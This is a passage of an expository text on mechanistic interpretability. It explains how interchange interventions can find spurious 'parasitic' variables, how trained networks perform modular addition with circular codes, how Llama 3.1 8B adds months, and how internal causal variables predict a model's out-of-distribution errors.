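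In (gender, number) coordinates, "man" is (−2, −1) and "woman" is (2, −1). We copy the coordinate along the 45-degree direction from "woman" into "man". This coordinate depends on gender plus number, which is −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Copying it therefore raises the sum for "man" by 4, which adds 2 to each value and gives (0, 1). Because number has moved from −1 to +1, the model now prefers "are" to "is" after "the man", although the model never uses gender.

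If gender were only −1 or +1, the sums would be −2 and 0. The swap would add 1 to each value, and number would stop exactly at 0. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it cannot amplify a weak signal. A general linear map can read along a direction r and write along another direction w:

new activations = base + (r · (source − base)) w, where r · w = 1

With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the map takes the difference in gender, which is 2, and adds it to both values, so number now reaches +1. A larger second entry in w would compensate for an even weaker gender signal, but it would also magnify differences between inputs of the same gender. Sutter and colleagues therefore prove their theorem for linear maps only when these differences are small compared with the distance to the point where the output changes. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

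The gender example does not quite pass the full test of causal abstraction. Consider the algorithm "singular verb for a masculine subject, plural verb for a feminine one", with gender at −2 or +2:

| Base | Source | Number after the swap | Verb | The algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | man | −1 | singular | singular |
| man | woman | +1 | plural | plural |
| woman | man | −3 | singular | singular |
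| woman | woman | −1 | singular | plural |

The last row fails because the swap has no effect, so the model still gives "woman" a singular verb. Sutter and colleagues' agreement experiment required only that swaps within a gender leave the odds unchanged. A parasite is more dangerous when the network already gives the algorithm's answer on every ordinary input, because then no row reveals it.

### Verbs and carried ones

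To find parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to two of the coordinates. They swapped one of the two resulting coordinates between runs. These maps are only slightly more flexible than the rotations in DAS.

The first experiment tested whether a subject's gender could be made to control the number of the verb in Pythia-1b, a language model with a billion parameters. Training used 400 pairs of sentences, and testing used 50 others. The new maps had strong effects across many layers and did better than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, a swap in the best layer multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the new maps and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both multiplied the odds by about 12, so restricting the maps to rotations does not prevent the problem.

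The second task was adding two-digit numbers with Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of the answers right. An earlier benchmark included the hypothesis that the model stores whether to carry a one, but researchers had failed to find this variable using rotations. For 27 + 64 = 91 the carry is 1, and for 18 + 11 = 29 it is 0. Copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. The new maps produced the expected changes with high accuracy on 1,000 held-out examples, which would normally count as evidence that they had found the carry.

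Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by some other amount. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9. No sensible method of addition uses a carried one to turn 91 into 84. The success with 10 is therefore weak evidence about how the model adds.

In the first of two further checks on the carry, they moved activations to many points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded the change in the answer. The carry separated the inputs along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the perpendicular one. The plane for gender and verbs looked similar. But for genuine agreement between a subject's number and its verb, each group of inputs lay in the region that produced its own verb.

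Second, they removed the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The model evidently does not depend much on this plane. But this alone does not prove that the plane is unused, because the fall is slightly larger than expected from the random planes, and other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

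The definition of a parasite depends on what it means for two directions to be independent, a term that Sutter and colleagues say they use informally. They suggest that either of two conditions should usually be enough. One is that the directions concern unrelated features of the training data, as gender and verb number do in English. The other is that the directions do not interact inside the model, so that moving along one does not shift the point at which the other changes the output. Carrying and adding ten are related, so the first condition does not apply to them, and the experiment with other amounts is more persuasive evidence.

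Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the model has a carry variable, which it could store in a non-linear form. They recommend using flexible maps on hard tasks, since simple maps may miss real variables, and then checking whether the apparent route is parasitic.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the gender example, copying all of the activations for "woman" into "man" changes gender but leaves number at −1, so the verb stays singular. However, copying only the part of those activations along the 45-degree direction changes the verb.

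Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use this comparison as a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. Copying the whole state at a location involves no learning, so its effect shows what the network itself does with the difference between two inputs. They prove that if we split the state into orthogonal parts, the effects of the parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the gender example, one diagonal raises number by 2 and the other lowers it by 2.

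Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 18,221 locations in six small language models. At 16,489 of them, DAS with its usual training objective changed the output significantly more than the whole state did. At 4,300 locations, the whole state had no significant effect in the expected direction, even together with one other location, although the effects of DAS there were mostly small. The usual objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

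The comparison measures the size of an effect and cannot show which variable a direction carries. In the three-unit network, copying the misleading diagonal has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state. In GPT-2 small, copying the direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than copying the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the model uses that direction. The comparison is also less informative for the carry, because copying the whole state from 18 + 11 could also copy the answer, 29.

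### Inputs that always agree and causes that hide each other

An algorithm can also pass an interchange test while using the wrong input. Suppose a circuit with inputs a and b copies a to an internal unit and from there to the output, ignoring b. If the only inputs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1), an algorithm that copies b to the same unit and then to the output passes every interchange intervention. The mistake appears only on an input such as (1, 0), where the circuit outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0.

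Tests of language models can have the same gap. If every test sentence is like "The keys are", we cannot tell whether a model matches the verb to the subject or to the nearest noun. "The keys to the cabinet are" distinguishes the two because the subject is plural and the nearest noun is singular. We could make the wrong algorithm's predictions correct by adding the condition that a equals b, but we would still be wrong about the cause.

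Changing a without changing b would also answer the question, but it creates a combination of values that no real input produces. Such combinations made the diagonal in the three-unit network misleading. It is safer to find real inputs on which a and b differ, if there are any.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes the opposite error, in which a test misses a real cause. Most causal methods involve changing one thing and checking whether the output changes. If two parts of a network are each sufficient for the output, changing either one alone has no effect, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters. In the XOR network with four hidden units, for example, testing the pair P and Q and then the pair R and S would miss both.

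Mueller also warns that causal links of this kind do not always form chains: A can affect B, and B can affect C, without A affecting C. Suppose a unit is 1 for some inputs and 2 for others, and the network outputs "yes" whenever the unit is above 0. Changing the input can change the unit, and setting the unit to 0 changes the output. But changing the input never changes the output, because the unit stays above 0. Someone who tested the two links separately and joined them would wrongly conclude that the input affects the output through this unit.

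### Checks against false routes

One common control is to train the same map on a network with random weights. If the map succeeds there too, its success on the trained network shows little about what training produced. This control revealed a problem when GPT-2 was given random feed-forward weights, and again when untrained models passed the test with flexible non-linear maps. But it might miss a parasite, because a parasite needs a direction that steers the output in the intended way, and an untrained network may not have one. A better control for parasites is to keep the trained network and train the map to produce an absurd effect, such as a carry that adds 7.

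Testing on new inputs reveals maps that have memorised their training examples, and it can separate inputs that happened to agree. But a parasite can also work on new inputs, because both of its directions may be general. In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues made the topic of a review control whether Llama 3.1 8B judged it positive or negative. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives that were not in its training examples, and multiplied the odds of the intended word by about 37. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the excess effect often remained on new examples.

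The most direct check is to trace the proposed route through the weights. The added gender neuron has no outgoing connections, so no later part of the model can use it. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues showed that the heads that record the giver's position write to the learned direction in the residual stream. They also worked out which direction most affects the later heads' choice between the names. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

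This kind of tracing is harder when nobody knows which parts of the model matter for a task. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that all the later heads ignore, so they could not simply look for a missing connection. They relied on earlier research to choose which heads to examine.

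## How trained networks add

Some networks are small enough for researchers to follow a proposed algorithm through every layer. Researchers often study networks that add, because they already know several ways to add and can look for each one. The evidence is strongest for small networks that only add. Language models also add, but to study how they do it, researchers have to combine swaps, removals and measurements of single neurons.

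### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. This means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised these and failed on the rest. It got nearly all the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

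The network had learned to place numbers on circles, as a clock face does. A clock adds modulo 12: three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. If we put each number n at an angle of wn, where w is 30°, its coordinates are cos(wn) and sin(wn). The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Look up the coordinates of a and b.
2. Compute the coordinates of the combined angle:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
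   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a+b−c)), and choose the highest.

For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°, and the coordinates are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Step 2 gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the coordinates of 30°, the angle for 1. Step 3 gives the answer 1 a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 a score of 0.87 each, and 7, on the opposite side, a score of −1.

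With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score only slightly higher than its neighbours. The network instead used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. Only the right answer scores well on all five. On a circle of frequency k, consecutive numbers are k × 360/113 degrees apart. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same two numbers are 172° apart, and the wrong answer scores −0.99.

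### Checking the weights

Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this algorithm in the network's weights and activations, without relying on interchange interventions. If the algorithm is right, the last step needs only ten directions in the activations of the feed-forward layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Using ten such directions, they rebuilt the weights leading from this layer to the scores with an error of less than 0.55%. Along each direction, cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) explained 93% to 98% of the variation in the activations.

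Removing the ten directions made the network perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else in that layer halved the network's error. Of the layer's 512 neurons, 433 could each be approximated well by a short formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing all 433 with their formulas raised the error by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures only what happens when we swap the values of the network's parts, while this evidence also concerns what those parts compute. A lookup table that had learned to pass the swap tests would not predict the weights.

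Knowing the frequencies also let Nanda and colleagues see what the network learned before its sudden improvement. Over the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training examples. From then until about pass 9,400 it built up the circles, so the algorithm was largely in place before performance on new pairs visibly improved. That improvement came in the next phase, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

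### Averaging instead of rotating

Step 2 multiplies activations by each other. Weighted sums cannot do this, but attention can, because it multiplies the activations at one position by strengths that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at a constant, so that it only added up its inputs. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm described above, and found that the networks with constant attention used a different one, which they called the "Pizza".

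The Pizza also starts with points on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. Its coordinates are

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The second factor is a direction at half the combined angle. The first factor sets the distance from the centre, and if it is negative, the point lies on the opposite side. The table shows three pairs of numbers that each add to 1 on the 12-hour clock.

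| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from centre | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 0.97 | 15° |
| 10 and 3 | (0.25, 0.07) | 0.26 | 15° |
| 6 and 7 | (−0.93, −0.25) | 0.97 | 195° |

All three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every possible answer has its own line, and the region nearest each line looks like a pair of opposite pizza slices.

Doubling the direction gives the answer, since 15° becomes 30° and 195° becomes 390°, which is the same angle. A network can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Each absolute value takes only two units. If the midpoint is (x, y), one version of the algorithm computes

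- α = |x| − |y|
- β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

and gives each answer c the score α cos(wc) + β sin(wc). For 10 and 3, α is 0.183 and β is 0.095. The answer 1 then scores 0.206, ahead of 12 with 0.183 and 2 with 0.174. For 12 and 1, the right answer leads by 0.085 instead of 0.023, because the midpoint is further from the centre.

The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 have different sums, 8 and 10, but both have their midpoint at the centre, so no calculation on the midpoint can distinguish them. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still easy to get wrong, so the network needs other circles on which the same numbers are closer together.

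### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of network answered every pair correctly. An interchange intervention on the final sum would probably succeed in both, since each represents the sum as an angle before choosing an answer. But the algorithms score the right answer differently. On each circle, the Clock always gives it a score of 1, while the Pizza gives it |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart the inputs are.

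Zhong and colleagues measured this contrast with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They calculated how much the right answer's score varied among input pairs with the same difference, then divided that by its variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the difference between the inputs explains nearly all the variation, as expected for the Pizza algorithm.

A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to each of the two input points affect the output. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two points, so nudging the first point has the same effect as nudging the second in the same way. In the Clock, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two effects, and it is close to 100% for the Pizza.

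| Measurement | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

Keeping only a single circle was a more direct test. The accuracy of the network with constant attention fell to 32.8% overall, and to zero for pairs at certain distances, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on distance. When each of three circles was isolated, the Pizza's formula explained over 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the Clock's formula explained about 75%. Someone who had tested only the Clock's formula might therefore have accepted it as a fair approximation.

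### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with different mixes of constant and ordinary attention. Networks with little ordinary attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a lot learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width makes the weighted sums more capable but helps attention less, because each attention strength is still a single number.

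Small changes to the random starting weights can also change which algorithm a network learns. Near the boundary between the two algorithms, some networks may use both, with some circles following the Clock and others the Pizza.

Many networks also ran several copies of one algorithm in parallel. The Pizza network had three main circles, each with a companion circle on which the angles were doubled, so that numbers opposite each other on the main circle coincided on the companion. The companions could handle inputs on which the main circles were weak, but they contributed little in the finished network and reached only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues think the companions were useful early in training and then faded as the penalty on large weights took effect.

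Trained networks can also add in ways other than the Clock and the Pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task met Zhong and colleagues' strict standard for circular codes, and the share was between 6% and 12% in networks with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks added.

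### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the split. For *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they trained 703 networks of each type and looked at the feed-forward neurons' values just before the network sets negative ones to zero. Most were close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal, the neuron's value depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza. The shifts were nearly equal with either kind of attention. Even the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published had the Pizza's disc of midpoints at this stage. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

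This is good evidence against a clean division, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of network are identical. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures and found that neither always separates networks with the two kinds of attention, though gradient symmetricity still differs strongly on average. They also report that a few neurons in networks with ordinary attention already carry a term in cos(w(a+b)), which attention must have produced. These networks therefore seem to use mostly the Pizza algorithm, with some multiplication.

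The dispute also limits what the earlier checks prove about the 113-number network. Most of them examined the output of the feed-forward layer, where a Pizza network also produces cos(w(a+b)), multiplied by a factor for distance. The checks are therefore better evidence that the network adds angles than that it uses the Clock's multiplications to do so.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both are versions of one more general algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number in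 that range is in both sets.

Because 113 is prime, it can't be divided this way, but circles can do something similar. On the circle for frequency 14, an answer's nearest neighbours are the numbers 8 above and 8 below it, then those 16 away, and so on. Each circle thus narrows the result to a set of roughly equivalent answers, and several circles together narrow it to one. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed to make the correct answer stand out clearly grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found this growth in trained networks of several designs.

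At this level the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, much as subtracting repeatedly and taking remainders are both Euclid's method. The lower level still matters because it determines which pairs are hard for a network to add. For example, the Pizza predicts weak scores for nearly opposite numbers, which the general algorithm does not.

Researchers' ability to recognize a network's algorithm can depend on how they describe its inputs. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examines networks that multiply modulo a prime, and relabels each number by its exponent when written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7 with base 3, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying 2 by 6 becomes adding the exponents 2 and 3, which gives 3⁵, or 5. With these labels, the networks use only a few frequencies and multiply by adding on a circle. Researchers had concluded that the networks had no simple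 method because they seemed to use every frequency at once under the original labels.

### Six months after August

Language models also place some concepts on circles, including the months and the days of the week. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not go halfway round the circle of months, as one would expect from that layout.

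The model's mistakes already suggest this. It was always right when the sum stayed within 12, but right only 55% of the time when the sum exceeded 12. On a circle, going from November to March would be no harder than going from January to May.

To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) at the last position of the question. The number of months to add reaches this position by layer 15 and the starting month by layer 18. Immediately before layer 18's feed-forward part, swapping the starting month between questions changed the answer as expected 93% of the time, and swapping the number to add did so 98% of the time. Immediately after it, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, while swapping the answer now worked 85% of the time. The results for days and hours were similar. So the feed-forward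 part apparently replaces the two inputs with something that determines the answer.

That something could be either February or 14, and these scores do not show which. Feucht and colleagues looked for the circle of months at this position and could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25. This is only weak evidence against direct rotation, because they searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most.

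### Swapping sums and months

A better test is to copy activations from one kind of question into another. If layer 18 produces a plain number, then its output for "6+8=" should also work in a question about months. When Feucht and colleagues copied that output into questions about months, the model answered "February" rather than "14", and did so about as often as it answers such questions correctly when nothing is copied in. The same swaps for days and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

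The reverse swap separates the two hypotheses more clearly. When Feucht and colleagues copied activations from questions about months into plain additions, the model gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15. A model that had worked modulo 12 would have the same result for both, because both mean March. Over 60% of these swaps produced the expected sum, counting cases where the model added an extra hundred, such as answering 114 instead of 14. The extra hundred may appear because questions about months never need a hundreds digit, so the copied activations leave it unspecified.

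The same swap can reveal a correct sum even when the model's answer is wrong. The model answered incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October, but when the activations from that question were swapped into an addition prompt, it produced 30, the sum of 20 and October's number, 10. Among the months questions that the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the swaps gave the right sum. In these cases the model appears to have added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

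These results are harder to dismiss than a high IIA. Feucht and colleagues found the directions separately for each task, so the month directions were never trained to produce numbers in an addition prompt. A map that had only learned to steer the model towards the right month would not be expected to produce 15 for one March and 3 for another.

### Twenty-eight neurons

To see how layer 18 represents the sum, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain additions, using each pair of probes to find the sum's position on a circle of a given period. They found clear signals for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. A number's position on each circle is its remainder when divided by the period, so 14 is at 0 for period 2, at 4 for periods 5 and 10, and at 14 for period 20. The same circles appeared for months, days and hours, although a period of 12 would have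 suited months better.

The researchers then used these probes to change the model's answers to other kinds of question. For "four months after March", they moved the activations from the positions for 7 to those for 6, and the model's answer tended to shift from July to June. They had to make the circles ten times larger to get this effect, and for some questions, including "three months after January", the intervention largely failed. Other parts of the model evidently contribute to the answer or counteract the change.

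A small group of neurons does most of the addition in layer 18. Feucht and colleagues selected the 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer's feed-forward neurons) whose outputs overlapped most with the directions DAS had found for sums. The table shows the model's accuracy when they silenced either these neurons or all the others in the layer. The questions about days, months and hours go no further than one full cycle.

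| Task | Unaltered | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. One neuron with a period of 5 multiplies two signals. For questions about hours, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. No single neuron gives the sum, but a group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing at roughly the right place on its circle. Two neurons with a period of 2 track whether the sum is odd or even. Silencing only these two moved some of the model's confidence to the numbers on either side of the correct answer.

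The strongest evidence that the model uses these directions is that silencing these 28 neurons cuts its accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. By contrast, the false carry variable that Sutter and colleagues found in the same model lay in a plane they could remove with almost no loss of accuracy. The circles also suggest how the model could add without a carry, since it could compute the remainders on division by 10 and by 100 in parallel.

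Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not examine how it converts 14 to February, the step where most of its mistakes seem to arise. The days of the week fit their account poorly. The swaps into plain addition worked only if Monday counted as 5, while steering worked best if Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing the results and say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. The silencing experiment shows that the 28 neurons matter for questions about days, but we do not yet know which sums they compute.

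### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of closely related models, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. It examined four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". It concluded that each model relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each make some answers more likely, rather than on a robust algorithm or memory alone.

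One neuron, for example, activates on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others activate when the first number is even, or when one of the two numbers in the problem falls within some interval. For 226 − 68, several of these neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for accurate answers, with a partly different set for each of the four arithmetic operations. A program matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule that the researchers had defined. To test the rules, they silenced all the neurons matched to one type of rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule applied, and by less on other problems. It presumably didn't fall further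 because several other rules supported each answer.

The two accounts largely match at the level of single neurons. A neuron that responds to multiples of 5 is one of Feucht and colleagues' components, and it could equally be one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. An algorithm can also add up many small contributions in no particular order, as the 113-number network does when it adds the scores from its five circles.

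The accounts differ on whether these neurons jointly compute the sum as an intermediate value or each directly raise the scores of certain answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same activations lead to "14" in an addition and to "February" in a question about months, so they cannot be directly raising the score of either word. This favours an algorithm that computes the sum first, at least for small sums.

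Nikankin and colleagues also contrast the heuristics with an algorithm because the models make mistakes. Mistakes alone do not rule out an algorithm, since the Pizza algorithm is well defined and still fails on opposite numbers. A better test is whether the proposed procedure predicts which problems the model gets wrong. They expected wrong answers where too few rules applied, but on average more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right. The rules' combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on the failed problems, but this explains the errors only after the activations have been measured.

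For larger numbers, the heuristics account may still be the better description. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 does not fit a circle with a period of 100, because the circle would not distinguish those results from 250 to 280. Nikankin and colleagues studied numbers up to 1,000, while Feucht and colleagues used numbers up to 100 in their additions, and the 28 neurons did worst when both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed neurons with longer periods. The model may therefore combine decimal circles with rougher rules about size. Nikankin and colleagues also note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single token, and that models that process one digit at a time might add differently.

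## What an identified algorithm explains about behaviour

Knowing that Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 and 8 before it names February is useful only if it helps people do something that a list of the model's answers would not. It might let them change the answers, predict answers to new questions, or understand why the model answers as it does. An explanation can help with one of these without the others, and people disagree about what counts as a network's algorithm partly because they want different ones.

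### Control, prediction and understanding

Control is the ability to change a system's output in a chosen way. In the toy network with h = 4x + 1 and output h/2 + 3/2, anyone who knows the last layer can raise h by 2 to increase the output by 1, without knowing whether h stands for x + 1 or 2x.

Prediction means saying what a system will do on an input before trying that input. A second copy of a network predicts the first one's behaviour perfectly without explaining it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network to an oracle when its workings are unknown. People can trust an oracle's next statement only for outside reasons, such as its past record.

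Understanding is harder to define. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link it to compression. On their account, we understand a set of observations when a shorter explanation lets us reproduce them or predict more. An equation and a starting position, for example, can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions. A zip file is also compressed, but reading one rarely helps anyone understand its contents. They therefore count only compressions that help people understand, which excludes zip files but leaves understanding partly undefined.

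### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher James Woodward holds that explaining an outcome means identifying what made a difference to it. A good explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and so shows how someone could, in principle, have changed the outcome. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* adopts this view.

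The hand-built network that compares two pairs answers "not alike" on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The mismatch in the second pair affected this answer, because the network would have answered "alike" if those two objects had matched. The answer would have been the same if the first pair had been two 0s instead of two 1s.

An odd alignment map can also meet this standard. If the four inputs of the two-bit network are the whole task, we can use the lookup table to answer every question about the stored bit V that an ordinary mapping would let us answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more anyone could demand of an explanation of one precisely defined behaviour.

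One could require that the changes be ones people can actually make. Geiger, Harding and Icard read Holland's (1986) slogan "no causation without manipulation" in this practical sense. This requirement would exclude maps too complicated to calculate, but not the two-bit table, which anyone can write out by hand.

Woodward's standard also gives no reason to prefer V to the rival algorithm's variable, whose table worked just as well. So for a single fixed task, the standard may not determine which algorithm to choose.

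### Arrows instead of faces

Geiger, Harding and Icard think the choice matters because people rarely want to explain only what a system does on a fixed task. People see a small sample of its behaviour and want to know what it would do elsewhere. Most tasks are also open-ended, so nobody could list all the inputs even in principle.

Suppose a child learns the same/different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces that smile or frown. We might explain her success by saying that she compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should manage a pair of shapes and a pair of arrows without more teaching, because the steps are the same. If she fails, she didn't learn the general algorithm, and the inner state we matched to B₂, the variable for the second pair, represented at most sameness within a narrower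 range, such as facial expressions.

The prediction about arrows assumes that the child's own mind turns arrows into values that the remaining steps can use. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the algorithm's vehicles must be native to how the system works. A table that a researcher compiled from shapes and faces would not help, because nothing in the child connects an arrow to an entry in the table. Flexible maps on an untrained language model failed similarly when the test sentences contained new names.

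An algorithm can apply to more kinds of input than a particular system running it can handle. Seiller notes that Euclid's *Elements* uses the method for finding a greatest common divisor on whole numbers in Book VII and on magnitudes, such as line segments, in Book X. Seiller counts these as one algorithm, defined by the properties its operations must have rather than by the things they operate on. A network trained on numbers might follow the same steps but be unable to take a line segment as input. To predict what the network does with new inputs, we need to know both how it encodes them and what steps it then follows.

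The argument's weak point is the word "native", which Geiger, Harding and Icard do not define. If it means "whatever predicts well on new inputs", then native vehicles predict well by definition. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this might justify the focus on linear maps, and that the right restriction could differ between brains and artificial networks. Tracing a variable through the weights would be a more independent check, since researchers can do it before seeing how the network handles new inputs.

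### Predicting which answers are wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether a model's internal variables help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least part of an algorithm. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and requires both.

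The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to locate the algorithm's variables on ordinary prompts. They then altered the prompts in ways that should not matter, such as giving prices in lira instead of dollars, adding typing errors, or rephrasing the question. The model made more mistakes on the altered prompts, and the researchers tried to predict which of its answers were wrong without knowing the right ones.

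Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the coordinates that hold one of the algorithm's variables.
2. Copy them into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether each of those runs now gives the output that the algorithm predicts.
4. Use the rate of success as a score. A high score means that the answer to the new prompt is probably right.

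Suppose the task is to name the recipient in a sentence about two people, and the model picks the person named first. If we copy the variable's state from that run into the model's runs on familiar sentences, the model should pick the first-named person in each of those too. If it does not, the original answer probably did not come from a clear value of the variable.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer, and with a probe they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The probe used activations from the last position in the prompt. The table shows the probability that each method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If they tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best version's score.

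| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits, new currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Naming the recipient, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
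| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. Its advantage was much smaller on ordinary prompts. On these prompts, the probe scored 0.955 on the price task, compared with 0.907 for counterfactual simulation, but it fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. This fits the argument about native vehicles. Many activations correlate with right answers on familiar prompts, but those that still do on unfamiliar prompts tend to be the ones the model uses to work out its answer.

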